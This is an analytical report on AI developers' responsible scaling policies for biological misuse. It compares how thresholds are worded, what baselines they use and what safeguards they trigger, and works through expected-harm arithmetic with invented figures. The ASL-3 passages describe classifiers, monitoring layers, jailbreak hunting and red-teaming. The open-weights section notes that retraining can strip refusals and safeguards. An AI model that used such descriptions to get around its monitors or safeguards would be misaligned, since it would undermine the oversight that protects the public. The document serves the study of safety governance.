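# Responsible scaling policies: how capability thresholds for biological misuse are set, measured and audited

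## What a responsible scaling policy is and where biological misuse comes in

A responsible scaling policy sets out which dangerous abilities an AI developer will look for in its models and what protections it will put in place once a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar documents under other titles. The policies began as voluntary promises, though some governments now require large developers to publish one. They cover a short list of extreme risks. Biological misuse, in which a person or group uses a model to help make and release a biological weapon, has been on that list from the start.

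### The if-then structure

In each policy, a company promises that if a model can do X, safeguards Y will be in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version in force that April, required heavier protection for any model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. The company had to defend such a model against misuse by users and secure its weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, well enough to stop non-state attackers from stealing them. In practice, the defences against misuse came to include classifiers, which are separate programs that read questions and answers and block the dangerous ones. A model well short of that ability to help with weapons could be released under the ordinary rules.

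This conditional structure lets a company decide how to respond to a danger before the danger exists. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had wanted a way to handle risks that were not present when it wrote the original policy but could emerge quickly. The structure also lets a company avoid placing heavy restrictions on weaker models.

Under the 2025 version, the company first checked whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one it had tested in full. A model met this condition if it had four times the effective compute, a measure that counts both computing power and gains in efficiency, or if six months' worth of improvements had been made to the methods people apply after training. If neither was true, testing stopped. Otherwise, staff ran a comprehensive assessment, in which they had to show that the model was unlikely to reach the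 threshold unless those post-training methods improved by a surprising amount. If they could show this, the ordinary safeguards stayed. If they could not, the company would treat the model as having reached the threshold, even without proof that it had. It would then add the stronger safeguards and test again to confirm that the model did not need the next level of safeguards.

### The basic terms

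Anthropic defines a capability threshold as a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a model poses meaningfully more risk under the existing safeguards and the company needs better ones. The threshold describes only what a model can do. The amount of harm also depends on how many people try to cause it and what other obstacles they face.

Biological thresholds depend largely on uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with a stated baseline. The baseline is the set of tools people are assumed to have anyway, such as internet search alone. Anthropic (2023) already used this idea in its first policy, which defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths, that an AI model directly caused and that would not have occurred without it.

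The choice of baseline can change how much uplift a test finds. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank IAPS, recommends counting absolute risk above a stated baseline. Its example is a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe that would have been impossible without AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead compares with a world that has access only to the best AI models of 2023. The IAPS baseline includes all the help a model gives, while Anthropic's excludes whatever the 2023 models could already do. Two teams using different baselines could therefore test the same model and correctly report different amounts of uplift.

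Asking people to build a weapon would be an irresponsible way to test for this ability, so testers use proxy tests, which are harmless or partial tasks. How well the results predict performance on the dangerous task is a matter of judgement, and much of the disagreement about biological evaluations is about that judgement.

A test result also depends on elicitation, which is testers' effort to draw out a model's full ability. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. In a review of its policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning or sampling several answers and keeping the best (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought the risk of a large underestimate was low.

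Ruling out a threshold means showing that a model is clearly below it. Failing to show that the model has crossed the threshold is not enough, because testers may be unable to show either that it has or that it hasn't. OpenAI was in this position with cyber capability in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out the critical level, the higher of its two, in a forthcoming model.

### Where the policies came from

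Anthropic credits the general framework to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. The first version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023. In it, the company publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023 to track, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks from more powerful models. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

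Anthropic had hoped that one developer's policy would push others to adopt their own. In its 2026 retrospective, the company calls this original plan a "race to the top" and counts the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks as a success of it. The order of events fits but is weak evidence of cause, because METR was promoting the same idea to everyone and the British government had drawn up its own list of good practices for AI companies, 27 of them by IAPS's count. OpenAI mentioned no competitor when it explained its framework, and wrote that it wanted a guide for spotting progress in capability and planning its response.

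The practice spread beyond these companies in May 2024, when AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each signatory agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk from its models would be intolerable unless the company had reduced it. Each company chooses its own thresholds, so they can differ between signatories.

All three frameworks have changed since. OpenAI issued a second version in April 2025 and was rewriting it in August 2026, as its models approached or crossed thresholds that largely date from 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anthropic published five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, one of which reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A claim that a model is below a threshold therefore needs a date.

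### Why biology was among the first categories

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists biological and chemical capabilities first among its tracked risks. The company chose its categories with a five-part test. According to The Decoder's summary of the revision, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Biological risks clearly meet the severity criterion, because even a few people can do enormous damage by releasing an agent that spreads from person to person. Anthropic now defines the harm behind its upper biological threshold by comparison with COVID-19.

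Few people have the skill to cause harm on that scale, and Anthropic describes this scarcity of expertise as the main barrier to developing novel weapons of this kind. The company justified its lower threshold in 2025 on the grounds that a model supplying part of the missing skill would enable more people to try. It added that it saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". OpenAI voiced the same worry that year, warning that its next models could help people with little or no scientific training create dangerous agents (Fortune, 2025).

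The argument rests on the empirical premise that a model can pass on the skill that people lack. A model can explain the part of a trained biologist's knowledge that is in print, but it is much less obvious that written advice can replace what comes from years of lab work. The possible harm is large enough to justify including biology and investigating the risk before this question is settled, but the case for any particular threshold depends on the answer.

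Biology also differs from many other dangerous subjects in how much of its knowledge serves medicine and research. OpenAI noted in a 2026 paper on biodefence that the capabilities which help scientists understand disease and develop therapies also bear on biological security. A developer could in principle remove a model's biological knowledge, but the model would then be much less useful to doctors and researchers. A threshold is a compromise that delays restrictions until the danger seems to justify them. The overlap makes measurement harder, because a high score on a biology exam is both a warning sign and what a medical researcher wants from a model, and measurability is the criterion of OpenAI's five that biology meets least well.

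### From named tests to arguments

Successive versions of Anthropic's policy came to reflect this difficulty. In 2023 the company specified its evaluations in advance, subject to its board's approval. The procedure called for testing every three months, 1% of compute set aside for elicitation, and a sixfold margin in scale between the model under test and the threshold. An outsider with access to the same tests could, in principle, have repeated them and compared results.

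Anthropic did not fully follow these rules in the first year. In its own review, it found that, besides the gaps in elicitation, one round of evaluations had finished three days late and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It concluded that it needed to track its compliance better and make the rules more flexible.

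Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October 2024, replaced the named tests with what the company called an affirmative case, in which staff had to argue from the best evidence available that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold. According to the changelog, tests fixed in advance might miss new risks or be triggered well before the level of real concern, and the most accurate tests changed so often that approving them beforehand had become impractical. The company also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritise frequent testing over good testing. It dropped the sixfold margin because it thought the science was too immature to determine how large a margin should be.

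The new rule was stricter in one respect, because a model could no longer qualify as safe merely by failing a list of tests drawn up a year earlier. But the company had also relaxed two of the rules it had just broken, the interval and the margin. Its reasons are plausible, but outsiders no longer had a fixed procedure to check them against.

In version 3.4, the current text of the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic writes that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It asks instead for a strong argument that users and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. In 2024 staff had to show that a model lacked an ability, but a developer can now concede the ability and argue that its safeguards contain the risk. Anthropic presents this standard as a recommendation for the whole industry, and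 expects to meet it for known biological weapons but does not guarantee that it will. The definition of catastrophe has also loosened. In 2023 it was based on deaths and financial damage, and it now refers to the most severe potential harms, a phrase Anthropic says it uses in its plain meaning.

Anthropic used biology as its main example of why it made the change. Its models had come to pass most of the quick biological tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not good evidence that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results remained ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time the trial ended. Under a policy still tied to the quick tests, Anthropic would have reached a clear conclusion that might have been wrong.

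The drawback is that the verdict now depends on who judges the argument. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that one party's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and suggests that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that because the design relies on flexibility and the company can rewrite the text at any time, the policy's central principle is trust, and readers should treat it as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

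Anthropic's reasons seem good against freezing a list of tests for years, but they are weaker against naming tests a few months ahead for a single generation of models. The company already publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers from all its deployed models, every three to six months. It could announce on the same schedule which test results would change its mind.

Some evidence suggests that careful readers of one company's case can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the automation of AI research, not biology. The reviewers, who had a private version of the report and other unpublished data, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

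Applying a responsible scaling policy to biological misuse raises four questions. Where should the capability threshold be, given the harm the developer wants to prevent? How can anyone measure how close a model is to that threshold using only safe tasks? Who decides when the evidence is mixed, and who outside the company can check?

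## How developers word their biological thresholds and what each one triggers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a biological threshold for attackers with limited skill or resources. Anthropic and OpenAI add a higher one for novel weapons, and in April 2026 Google added a lower one for attacks that would do less than severe harm. The wording differs enough that a model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. The consequences of crossing a threshold range from a review before release to a halt in development.

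### The current texts

Anthropic labels its two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since 8 July 2026, a model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2, which the company reworded in May 2026, concerns novel weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, from designing an agent through to releasing it. In footnotes, Anthropic says that there might be hundreds of such specialists, and that a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and several people with recent doctorates from top programmes.

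OpenAI's thresholds still come from its April 2025 framework. The company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, but *Path to Astra* still used it in September to classify OpenAI's new model, Astra, as Critical for cybersecurity. For biology, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Counterfactual assistance is help they would not otherwise have had, and OpenAI measures it against unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model is Critical if it can either enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat or, when connected to the right equipment, carry out the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

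Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers biology together with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN). Google calls its main thresholds critical capability levels and has one for this group, CBRN uplift level 1. A model reaches it by giving "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. The new tracked capability level also covers biology and applies when the same actors gain enough help to create a material risk of attacks that could do significant but not severe harm.

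Three other developers published frameworks in 2025 that treat biology differently. Amazon set its threshold at a model that could guide a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon, counting only help beyond publicly available research and tools. Meta started from catastrophic outcomes and considered whether a model would uniquely enable a scenario leading to one of them. OpenAI says Meta's framework informed its own criteria for which risks to track. xAI required its model to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries. A highly capable model could meet that requirement by refusing, so it measures safeguards and reveals little about capability.

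### Six parts of a threshold

The thresholds are easier to compare part by part: who the attacker is, what tools the attacker would have without the model, what kind of weapon is involved, how much the model helps, how much harm could follow, and how reliably the attacker must succeed.

| Threshold | Actor | Baseline | Kind of weapon | Degree of help | Size of harm | Reliability of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
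| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Not stated | Non-novel chemical or biological | Significant help to make or obtain, and deploy | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Well-resourced team | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Novel chemical or biological | Replaces a scarce specialist from design to release | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | The team "could" succeed; no rate given |
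| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools of 2021 | Known chemical or biological | Meaningful assistance that enables creation | Severe harm, defined elsewhere as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | Not stated | Novel, or regulated if fully automated | Enables an expert, or completes the work alone | Potentially millions of deaths | Not stated |
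| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Low to medium resourced actors | No generative AI | Any CBRN | Uplift in reference scenarios | Severe, without a figure | Part of expected harm; no rate given |
| Google, tracked level | Low to medium resourced actors | No generative AI | Any CBRN | Uplift in reference scenarios | Significant but not severe | "Material risk" of attacks |

Some of these differences would change how a model is classified. OpenAI's High level requires only help with creating a known threat, whereas Anthropic's CB-1 also requires help with deploying it. A model that helped novices with production alone could therefore reach High but fall short of CB-1. At the upper thresholds, OpenAI would class a model as Critical if it could run laboratory equipment and produce a known, regulated biological threat without human intervention. That capability alone would not meet Anthropic's CB-2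 threshold, which requires a novel weapon.

The largest gap is in the last column. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, points out that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If 100,000 people with the right background tried, that would be the difference between ten successes and 100,000. CB-1 doesn't specify a success rate either, or whether anyone must succeed at all, since a person can receive significant help and still fail. Amazon's "reliably" does address the success rate, but without a number. When a policy gives no success rate, the people who design the tests have to choose one, and two careful teams could choose very different rates.

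### One model, three baselines

A hypothetical example shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose researchers give teams a harmless proxy task. The share of teams that finish is 10% with the tools of 2021, 12% with today's internet but no generative AI, 20% with the best AI models of 2023, and 30% with a new model. Suppose also that a gain of 15 percentage points counts as significant, although none of the three companies names such a figure.

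The new model adds 20 points over OpenAI's baseline for High and 18 over Google's, so both gains exceed the threshold. It adds only 10 points over the 2023 models that Anthropic gives as its example for CB-2, which leaves it below the threshold. The results differ because the baselines differ, not because anyone made a mistake or measured anything differently.

High concerns novices and CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams, so the companies would be testing different people. CB-1 is closer to High, but Anthropic states no baseline for it. An evaluator would find that the model had crossed CB-1 if the baseline were the tools of 2021, but not if it were the AI of 2023, and could defend either choice from the text.

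Fixing a baseline in the past lets developers measure gains that add up across models. If they compared each model only with its predecessor, five successive gains of ten points would never cross a 15-point line, even though they total 50 points. But an old baseline becomes harder to reproduce. Testers cannot give volunteers the internet of 2021, and volunteers assigned to work without AI may still use what they learned from it in earlier years. Google's baseline does not require testers to recreate a particular year, but it has the same problem with volunteers' past AI use.

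### Capability and expected harm

Anthropic and OpenAI define their biological thresholds by what people could do with a model, whereas Google defines its own by how much more harm would probably result if people had the model. Expected harm is the number of attempts, multiplied by the chance that each succeeds, multiplied by the harm from a success. Deciding whether a model meets Google's threshold therefore requires facts about attackers as well as the model.

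Two analysts could agree that a model raises a typical attacker's chance of success by two percentage points and still reach opposite verdicts, because they expect different numbers of attempts. If one expects a single attempt in the next decade and the other expects fifty, the first would predict 0.02 additional successful attacks and the second would predict one. The verdict could also change while the model stayed the same, for instance if better vaccines reduced the harm from each attack.

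Wording a threshold in terms of harm addresses what people actually fear. A capability threshold also contains a judgement about harm, but leaves it implicit in words such as "significantly" and "meaningful". Google's version would be easier to check if its framework described the reference scenarios it mentions and gave a number of deaths or amount of damage for "severe". OpenAI defines severe harm in numbers, but does not say how likely that harm must become before a model is High.

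Google's staff cannot test expected harm directly, so they define it in terms of abilities. The company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, and sets each critical level at the minimum abilities a model would need to play a part in them. In practice, defining thresholds by harm is therefore closer to defining them by abilities than the wording suggests. Google also accepts that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

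### What OpenAI and Google do when a model crosses

OpenAI requires a model that reaches its High threshold to have strong safeguards against misuse before release and strong security during development. A model that reaches the Critical threshold must have safeguards against the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI also promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

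That halt could be short, because OpenAI itself decides what the standard requires. No biological case has publicly tested the promise to halt, but the framework uses almost the same words for cybersecurity. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI paused internal activities relating to Astra on 7 August 2026 until they met stricter security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI classed the model as Critical and described the safeguards for its release. A halt in biology could proceed similarly, though the safeguards would have to address a different kind of user and a harm that is harder to reverse.

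Google begins earlier, with an alert threshold set slightly below each critical level to catch a model that might reach that level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response. If it reaches the critical level, they must write a safety case, an assessable argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before the model is released externally. The tracked level requires only a simpler assessment of the remaining risk.

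Google does not require these misuse safeguards when it uses a model internally or develops it further. Its framework therefore has no biological equivalent of OpenAI's promise to halt development. Google argues that background checks and access restrictions already deal with the risk of misuse by insiders.

Google recommends better security for the weights of a model at CBRN uplift level 1. Its "Security Level 2+" starts from the second level of a scale published by RAND, an American research organisation, and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. Google reasons that a leak could be highly damaging because defences against some of these weapons are hard to build, but that the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it. But a skilled group could steal the weights and publish or sell them, so the eventual attacker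 would not need to be able to steal them.

### Anthropic's two columns

For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans alongside recommendations for the whole industry. It expects to carry out its plans whatever other companies do, but says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

For CB-1, Anthropic's own plans are close to what it asks of the whole industry. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections. It asks the industry for a strong argument for safety that covers both use of the model and theft of its weights. That argument would probably require restrictions that users cannot reliably get around and precautions against opportunistic theft.

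ASL stands for AI Safety Level. Anthropic once used the term for lists of controls that it fixed in advance for more capable models, but now uses it only for protections already in place. In a plan from October 2024, Anthropic described four layers of defence against misuse at ASL-3:

- Access controls adjust the safeguards to the user, so that the company can relax some restrictions for vetted partners with a beneficial purpose.
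- Classifiers work in real time and can intervene while the model is still writing.
- Slower monitoring looks at the output again, with a small model scanning for anything suspicious and a stronger one analysing what it finds.
- Staff search for new jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round the safeguards, and retrain the classifiers to resist them.

That plan was not binding. The 2026 policy is firmer, since it commits Anthropic to classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it used for this purpose. It also includes rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and red-teaming, in which testers attack the company's safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the rewards programmes it ran on its biological classifiers between April and September. The goal was for the system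 to find at least as much as all the outside participants together. Anthropic, which set the goal and judged the result itself, marked it complete in October.

ASL-3 also covers security. Under the 2024 plan, employees would need someone else's approval to access model weights. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer covers sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic explained that the danger at this level comes from many people using an unprotected model, and that a widely shared jailbreak is more likely to lead to this than a theft.

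For CB-2, the gap between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations to the industry is wider, and the plans fall well short. Anthropic plans to extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use, covering the most likely routes to a novel weapon. It will also identify the most worrying threats and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to them. It recommends that the industry make even a well-funded and well-staffed attacker unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably, or to cause catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably mean security roughly at RAND's fourth level out of five. It says it expects to meet its recommendation for CB-1, but makes no such statement for CB-2. A model could therefore cross the CB-2 threshold and remain on sale with weaker protections than Anthropic considers necessary across the industry.

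### The end of the pledge to hold back

Until February 2026, such a gap would have been a reason to stop, because Anthropic's pledge in its first policy applied regardless of what its competitors did. Version 3.0 of the policy withdrew that pledge.

Anthropic presented the change as a response to a collective-action problem. It argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, so restraint by one achieves little unless others show it too. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

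If its safeguards are inadequate, Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations: when it has a significant lead over its competitors, and when it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk. In the second situation, it must match or exceed their protections. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research, so a model could cross CB-1 and CB-2 without triggering either promise. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

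The policy advocate Nathan Calvin included Anthropic's policy change in a list of complaints about the company's conduct. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin charged that the new policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including aggressive filtering of biological content.

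*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is more sympathetic. It concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not follow. But GovAI also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee giving personal views adds that the old pledge was never as firm as it sounded. Anthropic had warned in the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

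The collective-action argument is strongest when several companies have equally dangerous models, because one company's pause prevents little harm if an attacker can use a rival's model. The argument is much weaker when Anthropic is the first to reach a biological threshold, because an attacker then has no equivalent model to use and a pause would reduce the risk for as long as the lead lasted. Anthropic accepts this reasoning for automated research, where it promises to delay if it has a clear lead, but its policy does not explain why biology should be different.

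In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. No pledge required the delay, and Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted it. The delay is evidence against the view that competition makes all unilateral restraint impossible, though six weeks is a modest test. Outsiders could not have predicted it from the policy, but with a pledge they would have known in advance what to expect.

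### Weighing what competitors have released

All three companies also allow for rivals' behaviour in less dramatic ways, usually by considering marginal risk, which is the danger a new model adds beyond that from models already available. In the invented example above, the new model raised the success rate to 30%. If a competitor's public model had already raised it to 28%, releasing the new one would add only two percentage points, even though the total gain over the tools of 2021 would be 20.

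In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if rivals release high-risk AI. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025), a press report, linked the change to growing commercial pressure to deploy models quickly. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

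As part of Google's ordinary review, staff deciding whether to release a model may consider whether another company's public model has reached the same capability level with less effective protections. They may also accept weaker security than the framework recommends if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. Google says its security recommendations will be of limited use unless the whole field adopts them. Oddly, Google judges whether a model has crossed the threshold by comparison with a world without generative AI, but considers rival AI when deciding how to respond.

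Anthropic requires a fuller explanation if it finds that the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. In its Risk Report, it must then compare competitors' models and protections with its own, discuss the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. When the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk others have already created.

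Judging a model by the risk it adds is reasonable for a single decision, because withholding a dangerous tool protects few people if an identical one is freely available. But if every company reasons this way, two developers could each justify weaker safeguards by pointing to the other's model, and neither would count the risk they had created together. A second model also gives attackers another set of safeguards to probe, so it usually adds some risk. OpenAI's condition that it remain more protective than the rival would slow such a decline in safeguards. Google's reviewers treat the rival's weaker protections as one factor among several and have no similar minimum.

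### Open weights

Most of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without the company's classifiers, monitoring or account bans. Users can also retrain it to stop refusing requests. Google says that both stolen and published weights may enable people to remove the safeguards and gain access to any dangerous abilities the model has. A developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

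For an open-weight model, a capability threshold acts mainly as a limit on release. The developer can keep the weights private or try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Under Meta's 2025 framework, for example, written when the company published the weights of its main models, Meta was not to release a model that gave significant uplift towards a catastrophic scenario. It was to stop development if a model would uniquely enable such a scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk.

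Anthropic's recommendation for CB-1 would have a similar effect. A developer has to show that stealing the weights would not make people significantly more dangerous, which is very hard to show for a capable model whose weights are free to download. Google has more flexibility because it can set aside its recommended security level if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. It must still meet the separate requirement to reduce the risk of misuse to an acceptable level, but reviewers may take other public models into account there too.

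Through the competitor clauses, an open release also affects companies that keep their weights private. Once a capable open model is available without working safeguards, every other developer can cite it to argue that its own model adds little marginal risk. A company with no published threshold could therefore weaken the protections that other companies' thresholds trigger.

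## Deriving a threshold from expected harm

The companies do not say in their biological thresholds how often attackers must succeed before a model counts as dangerous. One way to set that number is to decide how much extra harm a model may cause, then work back to the level of capability at which it would exceed that limit. The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are very uncertain. Researchers who tried the method on biology in 2026 concluded that they could not yet justify a number.

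### From tolerable harm to a capability level

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that a company first set a risk threshold, a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. The company would then build a risk model describing how an AI system's abilities could lead to that harm. Finally, it would set its capability threshold at the level of ability where the estimated risk exceeds the limit.

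They observed in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was. A threshold set this way can be too strict, because other obstacles may prevent the harm. Thresholds for two dangers may also represent very different amounts of risk without anyone noticing. Setting the limit on risk in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is acceptable.

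Because estimates of AI risk are unreliable, the paper recommends that companies use the calculation alongside expert judgement to inform where they set their capability thresholds. Companies would then base their decisions mainly on those thresholds, since capabilities are easier to test than risk.

Choosing the limit is a value judgement, and other industries offer only rough guidance. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator regards a plant's annual risk of killing any given member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. They think regulators have more legitimacy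 than companies to choose the limit, because the public would bear the harm.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented and are not estimates of the real danger. In symbols, expected harm is:

harm per year = N × P × H

N stands for attempts a year, P for the chance of success and H for the harm per success. Suppose a regulator will tolerate one added expected death a year from a model. An expected death is an average, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people counts as one. Suppose also that analysts expect 10 attempts a year and 10,000 deaths from each success. If the model changes only P, the largest tolerable rise in P is

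1 ÷ (10 × 10,000) = 1 in 100,000.

No trial could measure a change that small directly. Even if every participant failed, a trial would need about 300,000 people to show with 95% confidence that the success rate was below 1 in 100,000. Analysts therefore have to break P into parts and estimate each one.

The tolerable rise in P also depends heavily on N and H. Suppose the analysts estimate 10 to 100 attempts a year and 10,000 to 100,000 deaths per success. With the same model and tolerance, the tolerable rise is 1 in 100,000 at the bottom of both ranges and 1 in 10 million at the top, a hundredfold difference. If the ranges also extended down to 1 attempt a year and 1,000 deaths per success, the tolerable rise would vary by a factor of 10,000.

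A model may also change N, the number of attempts. Suppose that without the model each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, which gives one expected death a year. If the model encourages more people to try and the number of attempts doubles from 10 to 20, expected deaths rise to two a year. That increase uses up the whole tolerance without any individual attacker becoming more capable, and no capability test would detect it.

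Measuring harm in expected deaths is open to dispute, because one very large disaster counts the same as many small ones that kill as many people in total. Some regulators are stricter about large disasters. Under a Dutch nuclear rule that Koessler and colleagues describe, the permitted likelihood falls with the square of the number of deaths. The rule would allow an event that kills 10,000 people a chance of 1 in 100 billion a year. A limit of one expected death a year would allow the same event a chance of 1 in 10,000, which is ten million times higher.

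### Why the hardest stage matters most

An attacker has to complete several stages, and failing at any of them ends the plan. The chance that the whole plan succeeds is therefore a product:

P = p1 × p2 × ... × pk

Each p is the chance that an attacker who has completed all the earlier stages will complete the next one. This condition matters because the same people tend to be good at several stages. Suppose one team in ten can complete each of two stages, and it is the same team. Multiplying the two rates gives 1%, but 10% of teams can complete both stages.

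The table continues the invented example with four unnamed stages. The limit is the tolerable rise in P of 1 in 100,000.

| Case | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Whole plan | Rise compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 10% | 50% | 20% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | None |
| Help with stage 1 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 1 in 100,000 | 9 in 10 million | 8% of it |
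| Stages 1 to 3 made certain | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% of it |
| Help with stage 4 | 10% | 50% | 20% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | About 10 times |
| Help with stages 1 and 4 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 1 in 100 | 9 in 10,000 | About 90 times |

Raising the chance of completing stage 1 from 10% to 90% would be a large gain on a test, but it would use only 8% of the tolerated rise. Even a model that guaranteed success at the first three stages would stay just inside the limit, because P can never exceed the chance of completing the hardest stage.

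Help at an early stage matters much more once the last stage gets easier. In the table, the same improvement at stage 1 then increases the rise from 10 times the limit to 90 times. A developer that had rightly dismissed the early gain would have to reconsider it after any advance at stage 4, including one from another company's product.

### Filling in the numbers

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a procedure for producing such estimates. They developed it at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, and have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. It has six steps:

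1. Choose a small set of scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate all of these for attackers who make little or no use of AI, from historical rates and case studies where they exist.
4. Choose indicators of what a model can do, usually benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
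5. Ask experts how each estimate would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers into a range for the total harm.

Step 5 connects harm to capability. The experts consider about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each, they assume it is the hardest task the model can reliably solve and estimate the chance that an attacker with that model completes the attack step. They answer alone, discuss their reasons, then answer again, each time giving a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range.

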